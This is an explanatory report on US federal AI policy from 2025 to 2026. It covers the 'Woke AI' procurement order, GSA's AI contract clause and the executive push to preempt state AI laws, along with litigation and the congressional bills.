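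Vought's memo lets agencies ask how a company trained its model, and the order covers how companies develop models. But the memo also lists customizable instructions, added to the base model's own, among the controls that agencies can ask about. A vendor that relies on these instructions could leave its public product unchanged. The memo would probably be easier to defend in court than an agency's demand that a company retrain its model.

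The Brennan Center said it was too early to know how companies would comply, but warned that they might block questions on sensitive topics or steer their models toward the administration's views. The memo requires neither, and it lets agencies ask vendors to disclose their filters. The center also conceded that the order gives vendors "wiggle room". It worried that officials might threaten a company after an offensive answer went viral, and the memo does little to prevent that. A company may give in well before an agency terminates its contract because it fears losing future ones.

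Brookings' *Trump's executive orders politicize AI* (2025) objects mainly to the order's vagueness. It gives the example of Missouri's attorney general, who wrote to Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Meta because their chatbots had ranked Trump last among recent presidents on antisemitism. He acted as a state official, but a federal contracting officer could receive the same complaint. Vought's memo would not settle it, because the memo never defines an ideological dogma and gives no way to decide whether such a ranking is flawed analysis, a partisan judgment or a reasonable answer to a loaded question.

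Brookings also asked whether companies that work to reduce discrimination in their models would now be too "woke" for federal contracts. This concern now has less support, because Vought treats testing for bias as evidence of compliance, and the Energy Department tells its staff to consider civil rights and require plans to reduce bias.

The best defense of the order is that it regulates a product the government pays for and leaves companies free to sell any model to everyone else. Federal employees need accurate answers, and a model that puts diversity ahead of historical accuracy can give them wrong ones. Companies can meet the neutrality rule by disclosing their judgments, without adopting the president's. The memo supports this defense fairly well, since it mostly requires documentation.

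The defense is weakest on DEI because a neutral rule would not need to name one side's ideas. A company suing over the order could quote Sacks on the order's main target, or Trump's complaint at the signing about "woke Marxist lunacy". Vought left DEI out of his memo, but he cannot amend the order, and agencies must still follow it.

### GSA's three attempts at a clause

In March 2026, GSA published *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (GSA, 2026), its first draft of the contract language that Sacks had promised. The draft restored the reference to DEI that Vought had dropped and let the government test models against benchmarks it could keep secret. It also barred AI systems from refusing requests because of a vendor's discretionary policies.

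That last provision had little to do with "woke" AI. Earlier in the year, the Pentagon had demanded that Anthropic accept "any lawful use" of its models. Anthropic refused, and the government designated it a supply chain risk and removed it from GSA's main contract program, according to Baker Botts' *GSA's New AI Clause*. *GSA Releases Draft AI Clause Ahead of Upcoming MAS Refresh* (2026), by the law firm Burr & Forman, describes the draft as following the government's "very public breakup" with the company. The government had used purchasing to put heavy pressure on an AI company, but not by enforcing the Unbiased AI Principles.

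GSA revised the clause in June. Venable's *GSA Proposes Revisions to Clause on Basic Safeguarding of Data* (2026) reports that the agency removed the DEI reference but spelled out the neutrality rule in more detail. Crowell & Moring's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026) lists new protections for contractors.

The clause drew more than 75 comments, FedScoop's Will reported in *Revised GSA AI clause hasn't fully calmed industry concerns, comments show* (2026). A contractors' coalition said that companies supplying other firms' models cannot guarantee that those models are neutral. Palantir, which supplies other firms' models, asked GSA to withdraw the clause and argued that the agency had no authority to write a government-wide rule. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC) and other civil liberties groups warned that undefined standards and government-run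 tests could let an administration pressure developers into changing their models.

GSA made concessions on much of this in the final clause, which took effect on October 19. The table shows how the requirements changed from the order to the final clause.

| Text | Rule on ideology | Consequences for the vendor |
|---|---|---|
| Executive order, July 2025 | No manipulation in favor of "ideological dogmas such as DEI" | Pays removal costs if the agency terminates the contract after allowing time for a fix |
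| OMB memo, December 2025 | Same rule, without "such as DEI" | Can lose the contract if it refuses to correct a violation |
| GSA draft, March 2026 | Restores the reference to DEI | Suspension until it fixes the problem; pays reasonable removal costs after termination |
| GSA draft, June 2026 | Drops DEI; bans embedding partisan judgments through training data, fine-tuning or system prompts | Written notice and a chance to fix the problem before termination; capped removal costs |
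| GSA final clause, October 2026 | "Reasonable efforts" to make the model accurate and objective | Suspension at any time; removal costs capped at 25 percent of the affected order |

GSA issued the clause as a "class deviation", a departure from its own regulations that it can use before completing a formal rulemaking, according to Will's *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* (2026). On a $4 million order, the cap would limit a vendor's removal costs to $1 million. Wiley's *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause* (2026) says GSA planned to add the clause to its main contract program on November 6.

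GSA kept most of the truth-seeking principle and dropped the explicit neutrality rule. Jessica Tillipman, a procurement law expert at George Washington University, responded "Hallelujah" and said the change reflected how unworkable the requirement was (Will, "Hallelujah", 2026). Vendors must still provide documents related to the Unbiased AI Principles on request, and the government can still test models for "unsolicited ideological content". Corynne McSherry of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, said she did not know exactly what that phrase means. Quinn Anex-Ries of CDT expected the pared-back clause to do much less harm, but thought an official could still use it to try to coerce a vendor.

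By mid-October 2026, neither Will nor the law firms following GSA's clause had reported that an agency had ended a contract under the order or that anyone had sued over it. They also gave no example of a company changing a model to comply, although a company could do so without announcing it.

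## How did Kratsios and Sacks explain the use of orders, and what did they want from Congress?

Kratsios and Sacks explained particular decisions but did not offer a general theory of governing by executive order. Both said that Congress had to provide the lasting answer on state AI laws.

### Kratsios on acting quickly

Kratsios gave his fullest account on July 30, 2025, a week after the Action Plan came out, in an interview at the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank (transcript: CSIS, *Unpacking the White House AI Action Plan with OSTP Director Michael Kratsios*, 2025). His interviewer, Gregory Allen, had just complained that most government strategies are lists of nice things that officials wish would happen. Kratsios recalled that Trump's team had debated during the transition whether to replace Biden's order with another AI strategy, but decided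 they wanted "actions" that people could start on as soon as possible. So he was explaining why the administration wrote a list of tasks, not arguing that orders are better than statutes.

He also wanted a clean break with Biden's order, which he thought came from fear of hypothetical risks. He complained that Biden's reporting threshold of 10^26 operations was "pulled out of thin air", and that more than 33 models had already passed it.

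Kratsios's approach to regulation also reduces the need for new laws, because it relies on agencies that Congress empowered long ago. He criticized the European Union for writing one set of AI rules for every industry. He thought the Food and Drug Administration should regulate AI in medical diagnostics and transport regulators should handle self-driving cars, because they know those industries. He acknowledged doubts about whether these agencies understand AI well enough to keep up, but he expected them to improve.

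In September 2025 Kratsios testified to a Senate subcommittee, in a hearing published as the Senate Commerce Committee's *AI've Got a Plan* (2026). Senator Eric Schmitt complained that ChatGPT had given left-leaning one-word answers to his staff's questions. Kratsios replied that the executive branch has power over the technology it buys, and that companies were so keen to sell to the government that it had "a lot of leverage". By this account, the Woke AI order regulated purchasing because that was the tool available.

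Ted Cruz, who chairs the full committee, asked whether the United States could beat China in AI without Congress. Kratsios said there was "only so much" that the executive branch could do on its own. He pointed to Trump's first AI order, from February 2019. The following year, Congress passed the National AI Initiative Act, which wrote many of the order's activities into law. Kratsios called this "an early template", which is the closest he came to describing a general method in which the president acts first and Congress then makes the parts it supports permanent.

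### Four matters for Congress

When Allen asked about legislative priorities, Kratsios said he didn't think the administration necessarily had any. But he named four matters that Congress needed to handle or could usefully take up:

- **Preemption**, the rule by which valid federal law displaces conflicting state law. Kratsios said this was mostly up to Congress.
- **Copyright**, specifically whether training a model on copyrighted work counts as fair use. The courts were considering the question, and he saw little that the executive branch could do.
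- **The Center for AI Standards and Innovation** at the Commerce Department. He thought a law could give it "statutory cover" for its long-term work.
- **Research funding** for AI at the National Science Foundation and other agencies.

Axios reported that the administration wanted Congress's help in these areas. That is slightly stronger than what Kratsios said, at least about copyright. He called the issue controversial and left it to Congress to take up if it wished.

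At the Senate hearing, he also said permitting reform had to remain a priority for both branches, and he welcomed a law on online privacy. He backed the idea behind Cruz's Sandbox Act, which would let companies ask for two-year waivers from federal rules that hinder AI products.

Tammy Baldwin, the subcommittee's senior Democrat, pointed out that the administration had canceled more than $800 million in National Science Foundation grants and $8.9 billion in National Institutes of Health grants. Canceling grants on this scale weakens the administration's case for asking Congress to spend more on AI research.

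### What Kratsios said about state laws

On July 24, 2025, the day after the Action Plan came out, Kratsios said at a Consumer Technology Association event that "it's not executive branch action that's going to solve this problem". GovCIO Media's *White House Science Chief* presents this as a comment on American AI innovation in general and doesn't specify which problem he meant. He was probably talking about state laws, because in his next sentence he asked for a solution that could pass Congress and met the bar Trump had set the day before, in a speech that attacked the idea of 50 states regulating AI separately.

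Kratsios's remarks at CSIS six days later support this reading. Allen asked whether the administration meant to do everything it could against state AI laws without Congress. Allen mentioned the Action Plan's ideas of considering a state's AI rules when awarding grants and having the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) examine its legal authority. Kratsios called both "pretty niche" and said there was "not as much as you think you could do alone from the executive branch". He said the ultimate solution required Congress and some kind of bipartisan action.

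House Republicans had put a ten-year moratorium on state AI regulation into the One Big Beautiful Bill, but the Senate voted 99–1 to remove it on July 1, 2025. Quinlan (2025), in *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws*, reported in November that Republicans were circulating new language to preempt state AI laws. In early December, they failed to attach it to the must-pass annual defense bill. On December 11, Trump signed an order that used both tools Kratsios had called niche.

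### Sacks's case for one rulebook

Sacks defended the coming order in a post on X on December 8. In *One Rulebook for AI*, he denied proposing an "AI amnesty" or an "AI moratorium". He called the issue "a question of jurisdiction" (Benzinga, 2025).

MRC Free Speech America, a conservative group that campaigns against online censorship, also quotes Sacks as saying that a company may develop a model in one state, train it in another, run it in a third and deliver it over national networks. He called this "clearly interstate commerce", which he said the framers of the Constitution meant the federal government to regulate.

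This is a good argument for a federal statute but a weak one for an executive order, because the Constitution gives Congress the power over interstate commerce. Courts sometimes strike down state laws that burden interstate commerce even when Congress has not acted, but they are hard to persuade. In 2023 the Supreme Court upheld a California law that bans the sale of pork from tightly confined pigs, although farmers in other states raise nearly all the pork Californians eat.

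Sacks's practical argument was about compliance. In a Bloomberg interview the day after Trump signed the order, carried by Insurance Journal (2025), he said that "fifty different states running in fifty different directions" would be hard on small companies and start-ups. Kratsios had made the same point at CSIS, saying that a company worth trillions can afford the lawyers but a start-up can't. Sacks's post mentioned more than a thousand state AI bills, but companies have to comply only with the ones that pass.

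He also complained that California, Colorado and Illinois were trying to punish "algorithmic discrimination", which broadly means AI output that leads to worse decisions about people in protected groups. He said this kind of "ideological meddling" had produced the "black George Washington" images from Google's Gemini. That example is weak evidence about the effects of state laws, because Gemini generated the images in February 2024, three months before Colorado enacted its law.

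Sacks presented the order as a step toward a common standard that the administration would develop with Congress. Trump wrote in the order that until a national standard exists, his administration must "check the most onerous and excessive laws" from the states.

### The tools in the December order

Only a valid federal law, such as a statute or a regulation that a statute authorizes, can preempt state law. A president's statement of policy is neither, so the White House order puts pressure on states without canceling any of their laws.

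| Tool | Deadline | What stands between it and preemption |
|---|---|---|
| Justice Department task force to challenge state AI laws | January 10, 2026 | A judge must find that the state law violates the Constitution or conflicts with federal law |
| Commerce Department list of "onerous" state laws | March 11, 2026 | The list only identifies targets |
| Notice denying listed states some federal broadband money | March 11, 2026 | A state can keep its law and lose the money |
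| Conditions on other discretionary grants | None | A state can refuse the grant, and the agency needs legal authority for the condition |
| FCC proceeding on a national disclosure standard for AI models | 90 days after the Commerce list | The FCC only has to consider a standard, and needs authority from Congress to adopt one |
| Federal Trade Commission (FTC) policy statement | March 11, 2026 | A court can reject the agency's reading of the law |
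| Proposal for a preemption law | None | Congress must pass it |

The broadband penalty covers only "non-deployment" funds, meaning money for purposes other than building networks. Under the grant provision, agencies can consider asking a state that already has an offending law to sign an agreement not to enforce it while the grant lasts, which would leave the law in place.

The FTC statement relies on the most inventive legal theory. A 1914 federal statute bans deceptive business practices. The theory is that if a state law forces a company to alter a model's truthful answers, the company must deceive its customers to comply, so the federal ban should override the state law. It is hard to show that any state law does this. Even Trump wrote only that Colorado's law "may" force models to produce false results.

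Trump exempted several subjects from the proposal to Congress, including child safety, data center infrastructure, and states' own purchases and use of AI. Sacks and Kratsios both cited these exemptions to reassure critics. But the exemptions apply only to the proposal, and the order does not bar the task force from suing over a law on an exempt subject.

### Objections and replies

Hours after the signing, Senator Brian Schatz, a Democrat from Hawaii, said he would introduce a bill to repeal the order. He agreed that Congress had a responsibility to act quickly but argued that states must be free to protect the public "in the meantime". Trump and Schatz therefore disagreed mainly about who should govern AI until Congress sets a standard.

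Representative Zoe Lofgren, the senior Democrat on the House Science Committee, objected to the order in January 2026, when Kratsios appeared before one of the committee's subcommittees. According to Roll Call's *White House holds back on national AI framework specifics*, she said it tried to move power from the states and Congress to the executive branch, and that she believed it was unconstitutional. She also argued that Congress should not preempt the states while passing nothing itself.

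Her constitutional claim is hard to sustain against the whole order, because a president can tell his lawyers to sue and his advisers to draft a bill, and the order requires agencies to act within the law. The claim is much stronger against particular uses of the order, such as an agency withholding a grant on a condition that Congress never authorized. Her complaint about congressional inaction is harder for Sacks to answer, since he assumes in arguing for federal jurisdiction that the federal government will use it.

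Some of the sharpest resistance came from Republicans. Florida's governor, Ron DeSantis, worried that states would lose the power to protect their citizens and free speech. Sacks replied that conservative states could do little about bias because California has more market power and closer ties to AI developers, and that a federal rule would protect conservatives better. That depends on who writes the rule, and some conservatives feared that a future Democratic administration would use federal control against them.

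Senator Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee, whose amendment had removed the moratorium in July, told Kratsios at the September hearing that states had stepped in to protect musicians and other creators because Congress had proved incapable of doing so. In his post, Sacks pointed to existing federal copyright law as protection for creators, but that protection was uncertain because courts were still deciding whether the law covers AI training.

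In *Big Tech Always Gets Its Way With This White House*, Bloomberg columnist Lee (2025) doubted Sacks's warning that state rules would let China race ahead. He argued that the administration treated China as a threat only until American technology companies wanted to sell to it. The charge of inconsistency is fair, but it isn't a reply to the point about start-ups.

### Colorado, Minnesota and Illinois

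The Justice Department set up its task force in January 2026, according to AI Law Wiki's *DOJ Joins xAI Challenge to Colorado AI Law* (2026). The task force's first target was Colorado's AI law, which Sacks had called "probably the most excessive". Elon Musk's company xAI sued Colorado over the law in April, and on April 24 the department asked to join the case, its first intervention against a state AI law, as Axios' *Justice Department joins xAI challenge to Colorado AI law* (2026) reported.

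In its announcement, the Justice Department relied on the Constitution's guarantee of equal protection rather than Sacks's argument about interstate commerce. It objected that Colorado made companies prevent unintentional differences in outcomes between groups, while exempting some discrimination meant to increase diversity.

Colorado's attorney general then joined xAI and the department in asking the court to suspend the case's deadlines because state legislators might change the law. A magistrate judge shielded companies from penalties in the meantime, according to Bloomberg Government's *Colorado AI Bias Law Paused as Musk's xAI Seeks Injunction*. The replacement bill dropped the mandatory bias audits and moved the start date to January 2027, according to AI Law Wiki's *News DOJ Complaint xAI Colorado May 2026* (2026).

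The administration got much of what it wanted in Colorado without a ruling that the law was unconstitutional. It can claim some credit, but Colorado's legislators had already postponed the law once, in 2025, before the task force existed. In July, Sequeira (2026) reported in *Trump administration targets state AI laws over ideology* that a new federal proposal singled out Colorado's rules even though the state had already repealed them.

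The Justice Department was more cautious in Minnesota. A state law that took effect in August 2026 makes website and app owners liable if users can "nudify" images with AI, with penalties of up to $500,000. xAI sued on First Amendment grounds. Constantin (2026), in *DOJ backs xAI in fight over Minnesota nudify ban*, reported that the department argued the law went further than federal law and warned that heavy state rules could slow the industry, but took no position on whether the judge should block the law.

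The order did not stop states from legislating either. Illinois passed a safety bill for the most advanced models in 2026, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*.

### The framework and the bills

Kratsios and Sacks delivered their proposal to Congress on March 20, 2026. ZwillGen's *White House AI Policy Framework* (2026) lists the proposal's seven areas as child protection, effects on communities, intellectual property, free speech, innovation, workforce development and preemption. The proposal is a short list of recommendations and creates no legal obligations. The White House hoped to advance legislation within a few months, according to DLA Piper's *White House releases the National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2026). Six days after the release, Sacks left his post to co-chair the president's science and technology council, Reuters reported.

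Republicans disagreed about what the bill should contain. Blackburn released a draft called the Trump America AI Act two days before the framework came out. Alston & Bird found that it generally matched the White House's priorities but differed on copyright and developers' liability. She also proposed repealing Section 230, the law that shields online platforms from most lawsuits over what their users post.

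The main bipartisan effort came from Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat. Obernolte had told Kratsios in January that there should be a "federal lane" and a "state lane", and that Congress should mark the boundary. Obernolte and Trahan's June draft would have preempted state laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026).

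In July they introduced the FRONTIER Act, which revised part of the draft and narrowed its preemption. According to Capitol Releases, the bill would require the largest developers to publish safety frameworks, submit to independent audits, and report serious safety incidents to a new Commerce Department official. In *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes*, Americans for Responsible Innovation still objected to the preemption of state safeguards and the lack of a way for whistleblowers to report violations.

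Unlike the 2025 moratorium, the bill would replace state duties with federal ones, which offers states and safety advocates something in return. Scott Peters, a California Democrat, even repeated Sacks's complaint about a fifty-state patchwork in a statement released by Rep. Jay Obernolte's office. Supporters of such a bargain still have to agree on how strict the federal duties should be, and Trump called for a "minimally burdensome" standard in his order.

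### More executive action in 2026

While these bills were pending, Trump turned to voluntary agreements with AI companies, starting with the pre-release model reviews in his June 2026 order. The order was partly consistent with Kratsios's earlier statements. Less than a year before it, he had attacked Biden's "weird, arbitrary limits" on testing before deployment, but he had also said at CSIS that the government had a responsibility to evaluate models for chemical, biological and nuclear risks.

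On September 29, Trump and AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which uses the administration's new name for AI. The accord is also voluntary. Reuters reported on December 3 that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the month. The FRONTIER Act would legally require independent audits of the largest developers.

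By early December 2026, Congress had still not passed a general AI law or preempted state AI laws. Bills still pending when the new Congress begins in January will expire, and their sponsors will have to start again under Democratic control of both chambers. In *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, Smith (2026) expects the patchwork of state laws to survive the midterm elections but thinks the elections could lead to a federal standard.
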